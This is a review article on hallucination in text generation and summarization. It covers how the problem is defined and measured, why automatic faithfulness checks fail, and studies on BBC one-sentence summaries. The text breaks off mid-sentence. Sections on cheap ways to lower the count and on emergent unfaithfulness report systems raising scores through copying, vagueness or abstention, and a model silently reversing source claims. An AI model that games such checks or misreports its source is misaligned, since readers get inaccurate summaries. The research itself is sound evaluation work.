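# Hallucination in Language Generation: Can Unsupported Output Be Reduced Without Losing Fluency or Informativeness?

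## What unsupported output is, and what removing it can cost

In research on software that generates language, a hallucination is fluent output that lacks support. When the system works from a source, such as an article to summarize, a sentence to translate, a passage of background knowledge or a set of retrieved web pages, this means any content that the source does not support. When the system writes from memory, it means false statements. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reviews the problem across summarization, dialogue, question answering, translation and the description of tables. Its examples of harm are an invented detail in a summary of a patient's form and a wrong instruction in a translated medicine leaflet.

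Unsupported output is easy to remove if nothing else matters. A summarizer that copies the article's opening sentence will rarely state anything unsupported, and a chatbot that declines every question never will, but neither is much use. The value of a remedy depends on how many errors it removes and what else it removes along with them.

### How a language model comes to write unsupported text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its input is the source $x$ together with the tokens already written, and its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks the next token (the most probable one, or a random draw in which probable tokens win more often), appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $y$ is the product of the steps:

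$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Training raises this probability for texts that people wrote. To build a classic summarizer, engineers collect articles with human-written summaries, called references, and adjust the model to maximize the sum of $\log p$ over the references' tokens. The source affects this sum only by helping the model predict the next token. No term measures whether the source supports that token, which is why Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, remark that word-level likelihood does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful. Suppose most references about closures end with a length of time. The model will then give high probability to "for", a number and "months" in that position, and some number will still get the highest probability when an article gives no length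 of time.

Imperfect references make this worse. Ji and colleagues describe WikiBio, a dataset that pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia page with the page's first sentence; 62% of those sentences contain information missing from the box. Training on such pairs rewards the model for adding information that the source doesn't support. The survey also notes that the model continues human-written text during training but its own text in use, so an early error can lead to later ones, especially in long outputs. Random sampling, used to add variety, is also associated with more hallucination. And a large model retains facts from its training text, which can displace the source's information in the output. Today's chatbots go through further training with other goals, but they start from a model built to predict text. None of these faults makes the wording worse, so readers can't detect them from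 the style.

### One article, five summaries

An output is faithful if its source supports every statement in it, and factual if every statement in it is true, whether or not those statements appear in the source. A short invented article can illustrate the difference.

> The toy museum in Oslo will close in May for repairs. Inspectors found water damage in two of its six galleries, and fixing it will take nine months.

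| Summary | Kind | Does the article support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy museum in Oslo will close in May for repairs. | Copy | Yes | Yes |
| Water damage will shut an Oslo museum for nine months. | Faithful paraphrase | Yes | Yes |
| The toy museum in Oslo will close in May for six months. | Intrinsic hallucination | No | No |
| Water damage will shut a museum in Oslo, the capital of Norway. | True extrinsic addition | No | Yes |
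| Water damage will shut a museum in Oslo, the capital of Sweden. | False extrinsic addition | No | No |

The last column takes the article to be accurate. Had the newspaper printed the wrong month, the copy would stay faithful and become false.

The summary with "six months" applies a number describing the galleries to the closure, which makes it an intrinsic hallucination, one that misrepresents material in the source. Norway and Sweden are both extrinsic because neither is in the article, and a reader needs outside knowledge to tell which addition is true. Maynez and colleagues brought these two terms into summarization. Ji and colleagues define them slightly differently, reserving "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source. A summary that mentioned "the museum's own inspectors" would misuse the article's material without contradicting it, so its label would depend on which definition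 the annotator follows.

Whether adding "the capital of Norway" is a fault depends on the task. An editor writing for readers far from Europe might want it. Ji and colleagues note that tolerance for additions is very low in summarization and in describing tables, and higher in conversation, where a system should also be engaging. A measure of faithfulness alone gives the addition the same penalty whether it says Norway or Sweden.

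Fluency is how well formed and natural a text reads, whether or not its content is supported. All five summaries are fluent. Informativeness is how much relevant, supported content the reader gets. The paraphrase is arguably more informative than the copy because it gives the cause and length of the closure, though it omits the month. Abstraction is how much a text uses words that are not in its source. An extractive summary copies stretches of its source, while an abstractive one rewrites them, and most summaries lie in between.

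### A disputed word

Psychologists use "hallucination" for a perception with no outside stimulus. Ji and colleagues defend borrowing the word because hallucinated text is also hard to tell from the real thing at first glance. Critics such as the computer scientist Mary Shaw object that it humanizes software and makes plain errors sound like quirks. Some researchers prefer "fabrication" and others "confabulation", the clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. Another complaint is that "hallucination" no longer has a single meaning. In October, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) published *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, an audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% of those papers defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that research should separate hallucination from openly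 expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues would reserve the word for confident errors. They tried their scheme on short factual questions with no source text, so it does not settle how to classify a true statement that a summary adds to its source.

### Measuring how much a text copies

Copying the source is the simplest way to stay faithful to it, so anyone testing a remedy needs to measure how much copying it causes. The standard measures come from *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), a dataset of 1.3 million news articles with the summaries that newsrooms wrote for them. The procedure goes through a summary from left to right. At each position, it finds the longest run of words starting there that also appears word for word in the article. That run counts as a copied fragment, even if it is a single word. A word that does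 not appear in the article counts as new. The procedure then moves to the word after that fragment or new word.

Write $|S|$ for the number of words in the summary and $|f|$ for the length of a fragment $f$. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments, and density is the average length of the fragment to which a word belongs, with new words counting as zero:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f} |f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f} |f|^2$$

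Density squares the fragment length because each of the $|f|$ words in a fragment contributes $|f|$ to the average. In Grusky and colleagues' example, a ten-word summary with fragments of three and four words has coverage 0.7 and density (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5.

If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the copied museum summary is a single fragment of 11 words, so its coverage is 11/11 = 1 and its density is 121/11 = 11. The paraphrase has ten words. Its fragments are "water damage", "will", "Oslo", "museum", "for" and "nine months"; "shut" and "an" are new. Its coverage is 8/10 = 0.8 and its density is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/10 = 1.2. Coverage falls by only a fifth, because any English text on the subject will reuse "will", "for" and the names, while density falls to about a ninth of its value for the copied summary.

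In the intrinsic hallucination, "The toy museum in Oslo will close in May for six months", the first ten words are a single fragment of the article, and "six" and "months" each occur in it separately. Coverage is therefore 1, and density is (100 + 1 + 1)/12 = 8.5. The summary is wrong even though every word comes from the source. Copying makes errors less likely but does not guarantee that a summary is correct.

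### Three automatic checks of support, and what they miss

Checking whether a source supports a text requires careful reading, which is slow, and careful readers disagree. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) had three people judge each summary. The judges' agreement was 0.51 on one news dataset and 0.34 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Counting the words that an output shares with a reference is fast, but a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words. Researchers have therefore built programs that compare the output with the source itself, mostly by testing for entailment, by asking and answering questions, or by splitting the text into small facts.

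**Entailment.** Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is. Researchers train a classifier on sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither, then use it to estimate the probability that a source (A) entails its summary (B). Early attempts did poorly. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) argued that this was because the classifiers had been trained on single sentences but were applied to whole articles. They instead scored source sentences against summary sentences and combined the results. This reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% (guessing gives 50%), 5 points better than earlier work.

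Such classifiers can also mistake resemblance for support, which is a worse problem than plain inaccuracy. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared the scores of two entailment-based checks, FactCC and DAE, with human judgments of 16 summarizers. The scores correlated at 0.36 and 0.38 with the human judgments, but at 0.59 and 0.76 with density, a measure of how much a summary copies from its source. Both checks were good at identifying the more faithful of two summarizers when the pairs were drawn from the whole field. When the pairs were drawn only from summarizers that people had found faithful and that copied little, the checks picked the right one about 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Durmus and colleagues then trained a classifier whose internal representation could not be used to predict density,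 and it got 59% of those pairs right. A developer who tuned a summarizer against FactCC or DAE would in part be rewarding it for copying.

Newer classifiers have similar problems. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added an empty phrase, such as "the document discusses", to summaries. The scores from several trained checks rose by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as when people corrected actual errors. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, reworded summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers in seven ways meant to preserve the meaning. The scores from all six checks they tried changed to some degree, and negations that left the meaning intact were a common problem.

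In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, a general language model prompted to rate consistency was much less affected by the empty phrases, but it sometimes relied on prior knowledge. When they altered sources to contradict well-known facts, the model scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the corresponding error with unaltered sources. The rate is low, but the error confuses truth with support from the source, the two properties separated in the museum example.

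Wang and colleagues built QAGS, which picks out names and noun phrases in the summary and has one model write questions that those phrases answer. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average overlap between the paired answers. For the faulty museum summary, a question might be how long the museum will close. The summary gives "six months" and the article "nine months", which share one word of two, so the wrong answer still gets half the full score. The question "What is Oslo the capital of?" has no answer in the article, so QAGS penalizes a summary that correctly names Norway as well as one that wrongly names Sweden.

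On a dataset of fairly extractive summaries, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgment, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap measure. On more abstractive one-sentence summaries, its correlation was only 0.17. Because its questions are generated from names and noun phrases, QAGS can miss an error in a verb or in how firmly the summary asserts something. Mistakes by the models that write and answer the questions also carry over into its scores.

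**Atomic facts.** An atomic fact is a short statement that carries one piece of information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into a list $A$ of such facts and compute the share that a chosen body of knowledge, for instance Wikipedia, supports:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A \text{ that the knowledge source supports}}{|A|}$$

The definition assumes that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the knowledge source does not conflict with itself. Its main advantage is that it gives partial credit, but the score depends on how the text is split into facts. The "six months" summary might yield four facts: Oslo has a toy museum, the museum will close, the closure starts in May, and the closure lasts six months. Three have support, so the score is 0.75. If another annotator treats "the museum will close in May" as one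 fact, the score is 0.67. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of facts per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting does not consistently make a checker more accurate, at two to four times the cost.

A deeper problem is that true statements can add up to a false whole. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that models blended different people into one biography in which each sentence was true of one of them. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, created this kind of error deliberately. They split summaries of novels and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had a language model write a smooth story in the new order, so that causes and effects changed places. They then measured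 how often an evaluator scored the original summary above the shuffled one. FActScore did so 50.45% of the time, which is about chance. The best evaluator, gpt-4o-mini given both texts whole, reached 64.23%. That was a small model from 2024, and stronger ones may well do better, but a method that checks facts one by one cannot detect a change in their order. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

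### Four cheap ways to lower the count

A system can improve its score on such checks without getting any better at telling what its source supports.

A model can avoid unsupported output by copying its source. Wang and colleagues point out that their own measure gives its highest score when the "summary" is the entire source. Copying sacrifices abstraction, so the reader loses the benefits of new wording, such as plainer language or one sentence that draws on several paragraphs.

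Writing less can also raise the atomic score. Deleting "for six months" from the faulty museum summary raises it from 0.75 to 1, but the reader learns nothing new and no longer knows that the length of the closure was in question. Shorter texts also carry less information. *The Summary Loop* (2021) measured this by having a model restore words blanked out of a news article with only the summary to help. The model filled 73% of the blanks correctly with summaries averaging 45 words, and 48% with nine-word headlines.

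Vagueness is harder to spot. "A museum will have some work done to part of its building" has 12 words, like the "six months" summary, and the article supports it, but it is nearly useless to someone planning a visit. Few studies directly measure how vagueness helps a summary avoid unsupported claims. The closest evidence is another result from Ramprasad and Wallace, who submitted their empty phrases in place of summaries. On four of the checks, the phrases averaged more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries.

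Finally, a system can abstain by declining to answer or by leaving out a claim it is unsure of. FActScore averages only over the prompts that get a response, so a model that refuses the hard ones will look more accurate. Min and colleagues warn that both abstention and shorter answers can raise the score. Abstaining is often the right choice, but it also removes answers that would have been correct.

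A method that claims to reduce hallucination must therefore increase support without reducing fluency, informativeness, abstraction or readiness to answer. No single score can show this. Copying can be detected by measuring density, shortening by counting supported facts per output, and refusal by measuring the share of prompts answered. For vagueness, there is still no good substitute for asking people whether they learned what they needed to know from the text.

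## One-sentence summaries of BBC news

A summarizer can avoid most errors by copying, so testing how well a system writes in its own words requires a task that copying cannot solve. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced such a task, using articles from the BBC's website. These articles often open with a one-sentence summary, typically written by the article's author. Narayan and colleagues collected 226,711 such articles from 2010 to 2017 and used the opening sentence of each as the reference summary and the rest as the source. They called the dataset XSum, for "extreme summarization". Its sources average 431 words and its references 23. In this section, a hallucination is any content in a summary that the source does not support, whether or not it is true.

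More than a third of the words in XSum's references (36%) appear nowhere in the article, and neither do 83% of the two-word sequences. For the summaries that accompany CNN's articles, the figures are 17% and 54%. Narayan and colleagues also tested copying directly, using ROUGE, the standard measure of how closely a summary matches a reference. If $m$ is the number of words that the summary and reference share, and $|S|$ and $|R|$ are their lengths, then

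$$\text{ROUGE-1} = 100 \times \frac{2m}{|S| + |R|}$$

ROUGE-2 does the same for two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually treat ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as rough measures of informativeness and ROUGE-L as a rough measure of fluency. Narayan and colleagues had a program copy the sentence from each article that best matched the reference. Even with access to the reference, the program scored only 29.79 on ROUGE-1, compared with 50.38 on CNN's articles, where it could copy several sentences.

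One article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. Its 16-word reference summary says he will contest the 2016 election for the party. The best sentence to copy from the article, which is about the other parties' candidates, scores 34.1. A system's summary beginning "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London" scores 45.7, although nearly everything in it is wrong. Another system wrote "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election". Nine of its 11 words match the reference, so it scores 100 × 18/27 = 66.7.

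The year 2016 is in the reference but not in the article. If the last system had added it, its score would have risen to 71.4, while a wrong year would have lowered it only to 64.3. Guessing the year raises the score on average if the guess is right more than one time in three. This is a side effect of how Narayan and colleagues built the dataset. Removing the opening sentence stops a system from copying it, but also removes facts that the rest of the article does not repeat, such as a person's full name or office.

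### Three summaries in four

To count the consequences, Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and collected summaries from four systems trained on XSum. PTGEN reads the article word by word and can copy words from it. TCONVS2S, which Narayan and colleagues designed for this task, combines neighbouring words layer by layer and receives an estimate of the article's topics. TRANS2S and BERTS2S are transformers, the design behind today's language models. TRANS2S began training from random settings, while BERTS2S began from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of general text. With the reference summaries, this gave 2,500 summaries.

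Three annotators, trained in two pilot rounds, compared each summary with its article and marked every unsupported span as intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common, so the counts are conservative. In a second round, the annotators used Wikipedia and web searches to judge whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were nevertheless true. The researchers left out the reference summaries, presuming that the journalists had their facts right.

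| Share of summaries | PTGEN | TCONVS2S | TRANS2S | BERTS2S | Journalists (references) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an intrinsic hallucination | 19.9% | 17.7% | 19.1% | 16.9% | 7.4% |
| With an extrinsic hallucination | 63.3% | 71.5% | 68.1% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| With either kind | 75.3% | 78.5% | 79.3% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Faithful | 24.7% | 21.5% | 20.7% | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| Faithful or true | 27.3% | 26.9% | 25.3% | 34.7% | not tested |

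The systems added unsupported material about as often as the journalists whose sentences they were trained on, but the systems lacked the journalists' knowledge of the story. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of BERTS2S's hallucinations were false, though their detailed figures are 89% for BERTS2S and 93% to 97% for the other systems. These shares include cases where the annotators disagreed about the truth, and a whole summary counted as false if it had even one false detail.

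Noisy references explain less of the intrinsic hallucination, in which the systems garbled information that was in the article. Intrinsic hallucination was more than twice as common in the systems' summaries as in the journalists', and some of the journalists' cases were harmless, such as writing "President Obama" when the article mentions Obama and the presidency without connecting them.

A summary's wording gives little sign of whether it is unfaithful. The annotators agreed that something was incoherent in only 9.5% of BERTS2S's summaries. Across all the summaries, the correlation between incoherence and unfaithfulness was 0.07.

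### Copying words without their relations

PTGEN's copy mechanism looks like a natural defence. At each step the network computes the usual probability $p_{\text{vocab}}(w)$ for every word $w$ in its vocabulary. It also computes a weight $a_i$ for each position $i$ in the article, and these weights sum to 1. A number $g$ between 0 and 1, which the network recomputes at every step, sets the balance between writing freely and copying:

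$$p(w) = g \, p_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1 - g) \sum_{i:\, x_i = w} a_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the word at position $i$. When $g$ is low, the next word will probably come from the article, but the formula does not account for how the article relates that word to the others in the summary. For example, PTGEN generated "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". UKIP and Goldsmith are both in the article, but Goldsmith did not lead UKIP. "Nigel" is not in the article and presumably came from training articles about Nigel Farage, who did lead UKIP.

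PTGEN had the fewest summaries with extrinsic hallucinations of the four systems (63.3%) but the most with intrinsic ones (19.9%). Its lead on extrinsic hallucinations is doubtful, because its unsupported stretches were longer. The annotators marked 12,075 words in its summaries as extrinsic, compared with 9,302 in BERTS2S's. PTGEN hardly copied on this task, so the result is not evidence against copying itself. By Narayan and colleagues' count, only 4% of its four-word sequences came from the article, whereas the same design trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles copied more than 85%. Training on the BBC reference summaries had led PTGEN to rarely copy more than a word or two at a time.

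Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, edited finished summaries using words from the article. They focused on names and numbers because they had found unsupported names in 35.9% of the same 500 references and unsupported numbers in 18.2%. Their program finds names, dates and quantities that are not in the article, replaces them with others of the same kind that are, and uses a classifier to choose the best version. It changed 13.3% of the summaries from BART, a stronger pretrained summarizer. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, the share that experts judged faithful rose from 23.8% to 59.5%. Extrinsic hallucinations fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, but intrinsic ones rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. For example, one summary had correctly given Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, which was not in the article,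 and the program changed it to 39, an incorrect age taken from a number in the article.

### Choosing the best-supported summary

Maynez and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination by choosing among existing summaries. For each article, they scored the four systems' summaries with an entailment classifier and kept the one that the article was most likely to entail. Compared with always using BERTS2S, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.42 to 35.93.

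It is hard to tell from the drop in ROUGE-1 how much readers lost. The classifier often had to pick from the three other systems, whose ROUGE-1 scores lay between 30 and 32.3, so the score was almost certain to fall. Three quarters of the references also contain unsupported material, so a summary that leaves such material out will match them less well even if it includes everything important in the article. Some of the loss was avoidable, though. When the researchers trained the classifier further on their annotators' judgments, ROUGE-1 rose to 37.31, recovering more than half of the loss, and faithfulness stayed at 31.7%.

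The gain was small. More than two thirds of the chosen summaries still contained a hallucination, and choosing among four candidates cannot help when all of them do. Maynez and colleagues also warn that a summarizer could score well on such a classifier by copying an article's first sentence, a risk that grows when developers train the summarizer directly on the classifier's scores.

### Should a summary include what its writer knows?

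All these counts include true additions as faults, but Maynez and colleagues did not think every true addition was one. People naturally draw on background knowledge when they summarize in their own words. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to reflect what that audience needs. Maynez and colleagues would accept hallucinations that improve a summary, provided the summary is true given the article and the relevant background knowledge.

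In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) took up this position and supported it with better data. In their opening example, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Few readers would want the added title and first name removed. They checked 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 of BART's summaries of XSum articles. The article supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm, and 1.9% misused information from the article.

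So about half of the added details were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues had found about a tenth of hallucinated summaries to be true. The two results are compatible because BART is a stronger system than BERTS2S, and Cao and colleagues judged each detail separately, so a correct title still counted when the rest of the sentence was wrong. Cao and colleagues also assessed only details about who, where, when or how many, which left out false claims about what happened.

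Cao and colleagues then tried to keep the true additions and remove the false ones. For each detail, they computed the probability that a language model would fill it in given only the rest of the summary, and the probability that a second model would fill it in given the article as well. Both probabilities tended to be low for false additions. A simple classifier that used these probabilities and whether the detail appears in the article distinguished true details from false ones with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for a check that only looked for the detail in the article. But it caught only 56% of the false additions, which are the cases that matter most.

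They used the classifier to penalize false details in the references while training a summarizer. At the milder of two settings, the share of details that the classifier accepted rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 44.6 and the share of new two-word sequences stayed at about 75%. That is a small loss for the gain, though the gain was measured by the same classifier that guided the training. Scores on two independent automatic checks of faithfulness rose by less, from 34.6 to 37.3 and from 25.9 to 26.5.

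Cao and colleagues' own analysis contains a good argument for strictness. They traced many of the true additions to XSum's training articles, which end in 2017. Juncker left office in 2019, so a summarizer that had learned his title from those articles would keep adding it to summaries of later news, where it would be false. Also, a reader who has only the summary cannot tell which details came from the article.

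The problem is worse when the source conflicts with the system's knowledge. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that a summarizer should report a controversial claim as written, just as a program that extracts clinical notes should keep the symptoms a patient reported even if they make no medical sense. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair are identical except that one makes a claim that models accept and the other makes the opposite claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim as written for about 99% of the documents with accepted claims and 66.7% of the conflicting ones. Many of its failures on health, science and social bias were refusals, which a reader can see. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, more often reversed the claim without notice. On those topics, it did so in 6.2%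 of its summaries of conflicting documents before training on people's preferences between answers, and in 46.9% afterwards.

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination because the model suppresses content instead of inventing it. But a summary that reverses the meaning of its source is clearly unsupported. Maynez and colleagues' rule, which requires a summary to be true to both the article and the world, gives no guidance when the two disagree.

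Whether strict checking is right also depends on what the user asked for. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models on five kinds of source. For research papers summarized for the general public, the instructions invited explanations of technical terms. When checked against the source paper alone, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models averaged 0.741. When the checkers could also use the web, the human score rose to about the level of the other four datasets, because much of what the writers had added was true. On those four, where the instructions forbade additions, the human summaries scored higher than the models' even when checked against the source alone.

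In their scoring, Zahraei and colleagues accept a summary that reports the claim and adds a clearly separate disclaimer, which suggests a partial solution. Clearly labeling background knowledge would answer most of the objections to it, but a 23-word summary has little room for a label.

### From trained summarizers to prompted ones

Within two years of these studies, summarizers no longer needed to be trained on XSum's references. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that could follow written instructions to summarize articles in one sentence. They compared it with BRIO, then among the best summarizers trained on XSum, and with T0, a model trained on many tasks including XSum. For 100 new BBC articles, readers most often picked GPT-3's summary as the best (57%, against 30% for T0 and 20% for BRIO, with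 ties allowed). They picked BRIO's as the worst 56% of the time, mostly because of misleading or incorrect information. Yet on XSum's own test articles, GPT-3 scored only 28.78 on ROUGE-1, the field's standard measure, while BRIO scored 49.66. GPT-3's score was about what a summarizer would get by copying a sentence from the article.

The new articles still had their opening sentences, which gave GPT-3 an advantage because BRIO had not been trained on such input. BRIO's summaries were obvious failures for about 30% of the articles, and the researchers repaired those summaries as best they could. GPT-3 also used less new wording, with 42% of its two-word sequences absent from the article, compared with 61% of BRIO's.

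*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the cause. Three people rated each summary of 100 XSum articles. They judged the instruction-following GPT-3 faithful 97% of the time, compared with 57% and 58% for two summarizers trained on XSum and 37% for the dataset's reference summaries. Adding five XSum articles and their reference summaries to GPT-3's prompt as examples lowered its faithfulness to 77%, with no change to the model itself, and raised its coherence from 4.41 to 4.83 on a five-point scale.

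Leaving the references out was not enough. The original GPT-3, which had no further training to follow instructions, reached 80% and often strayed from the task. Zhang and colleagues also point out that summarizers trained on good references might do much better than those trained on XSum. Their experiment does establish that much of the problem Maynez and colleagues had measured came from the examples, and that removing them caused little loss that readers noticed.

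Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarize 100 BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles in about 50 words, and had GPT-3 do the same. GPT-3's summaries were less abstractive. They had a density of 12.1, compared with 2.07 for the writers', which means that GPT-3 copied much longer stretches of text. Readers saw no clear difference in how informative the summaries were, and liked both equally. Raters found the writers' summaries faithful 93% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-3's (98%), so people can reword an article heavily and seldom misreport it. It would take a comparison at equal levels of copying to show whether GPT-3 could reword as much and stay as faithful.

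Newer models have not clearly closed the gap with careful human writers. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on texts ranging from Chinese fiction to European law. Raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher, out of five, for informativeness and faithfulness, but preferred GPT's and Claude's for coherence. Asking the models to correct their own drafts slightly narrowed the gap in faithfulness, which the researchers suspect was partly because the models left out uncertain content. When language models judged summaries of research papers, the human lead in faithfulness grew with the length of the paper, from 0.26 points for the shortest third to 0.57 for the longest. A model that faithfully summarizes a 431-word BBC article may therefore do worse on a long report.

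## Do summarizers become faithful only by copying?

Summaries that stay close to their source's wording tend to contain fewer errors. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) tested this in *FEQA* with five summarizers, using news from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM) as well as XSum. They excluded output sentences that copied all or an unbroken part of a source sentence, then had people judge 200 of the remaining sentences from each system. Faithfulness ranged from 64% to 95% on CNN/DM. It ranged from 39% to 61% on XSum, where at least 97% of the three-word sequences in the judged sentences were new. As before, hallucination in this section means content that the source does not support, even if it is true.

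The two datasets differ in more than copying, though, and XSum's noisy references probably explain some of the gap. Within CNN/DM, the amount of copying is a poor guide to faithfulness. In the judged sentences from a pointer-generator, the same design as PTGEN, 13% of three-word sequences were new, and the sentences scored 70%. For BertSum, which builds on BERT, 39% were new and the sentences scored 95%. The comparison is a little unfair to the pointer-generator, because about 70% of its sentences were copies or excerpts and were not judged. But among the sentences that were reworded, BertSum's had more new wording and fewer mistakes.

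### Building a control curve

If a new training method raises both faithfulness and copying, the developer can't tell whether more copying alone explains the gain in faithfulness. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, built a control for this. They looked for datasets whose references had plenty of rewording but fewer unsupported additions than XSum's, and chose Gigaword and WikiHow. Gigaword contains about four million news items, each with an article's first sentence as the source and its headline as the reference. WikiHow pairs paragraphs of instructions with one-sentence summaries.

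They computed the coverage of each reference summary (the share of its words that appear in the source) and split the training set into four groups at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of coverage. For Gigaword, each group had between 903,000 and 986,000 examples. They trained one copy of BART on each group and a fifth, the baseline, on the full training set, without any technique to improve faithfulness. Each model wrote headlines for a random sample of 200 articles, and three people per headline judged whether the article fully supported it. A model's faithfulness score is the share of judges who said yes, averaged over its headlines.

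| Gigaword references used for training | Coverage of the model's headlines | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.25% | 71.83% |
| Second quarter | 60.57% | 79.50% |
| Third quarter | 73.64% | 86.67% |
| Most copied quarter | 86.94% | 89.17% |

The control curve connects these points with straight lines. Between the first two points, faithfulness rises by about 7.4 points for every ten-point increase in coverage. Between the last two, it rises by only 1.9, so copying has diminishing returns.

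To test another system, find the two neighbouring points $(c_1, f_1)$ and $(c_2, f_2)$ on either side of its coverage $c$, and read off the curve:

$$\text{curve}(c) = f_1 + \frac{c - c_1}{c_2 - c_1}\,(f_2 - f_1)$$

Ladhak and colleagues define effective faithfulness as how much more faithful a system is than a control that copies the same amount. In the simplest version, this is the system's score minus the control's score, $\text{curve}(c)$.

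### Dropping bad references, or just the bad words

They applied the test to two existing remedies, both of which try to stop a summarizer from learning from unsupported material in its references.

Loss truncation drops whole references from training. The usual training loss on a reference is the negative logarithm of its probability, which has no upper limit, so a few unpredictable references can have a large effect on the model. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source, such as the "Thursday" in a headline about a Microsoft release. Those headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. Their procedure trains on all the data first, because early losses are not very informative. It then tracks the losses on recent examples and skips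 any example whose loss is in the highest fraction $c$. On Gigaword they set $c$ to 0.6, which left roughly the most predictable 40% of examples.

They also offer a theoretical justification. Let TV be the total variation distance between the model's texts and the human ones, which is 0 if nobody could tell them apart and 1 if a perfect judge always could. Then

$$\text{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat{p}) + 2c + c^2$$

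where $\hat{p}$ is the model, $p_t$ is the distribution of human references after removing a fraction $c$, and KL measures the mismatch between the two. Without truncation, a single reference with zero probability under the model makes KL infinite and the bound useless. With truncation, the bound can stay finite. At $c = 0.6$, however, the last two terms alone come to 1.56, while TV² can never exceed 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at the setting they used, and the case for the method has to come from experiments. Crowd workers rated its headlines 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for the ordinary model's most probable headlines and 3.63 for the human ones. To get 3.79, Kang and Hashimoto also sampled many headlines and kept one from the most probable tenth, which cut a measure of diversity from 0.88 to 0.12. They acknowledge that truncation pushes the model toward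 easily predicted headlines. Words already in the source are usually easier to predict, so more copying is a likely side effect.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, remove single words instead. Their classifier, DAE (dependency arc entailment), takes the grammatical links between pairs of words in a summary and judges whether the source supports each one. If a garbled summary has seven games getting arrested, the source may support the link between "seven" and "games" but not the one between "games" and "arrested". They trained DAE on 2,000 of the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, ran it over XSum's training references, and changed the quantity that training maximizes to

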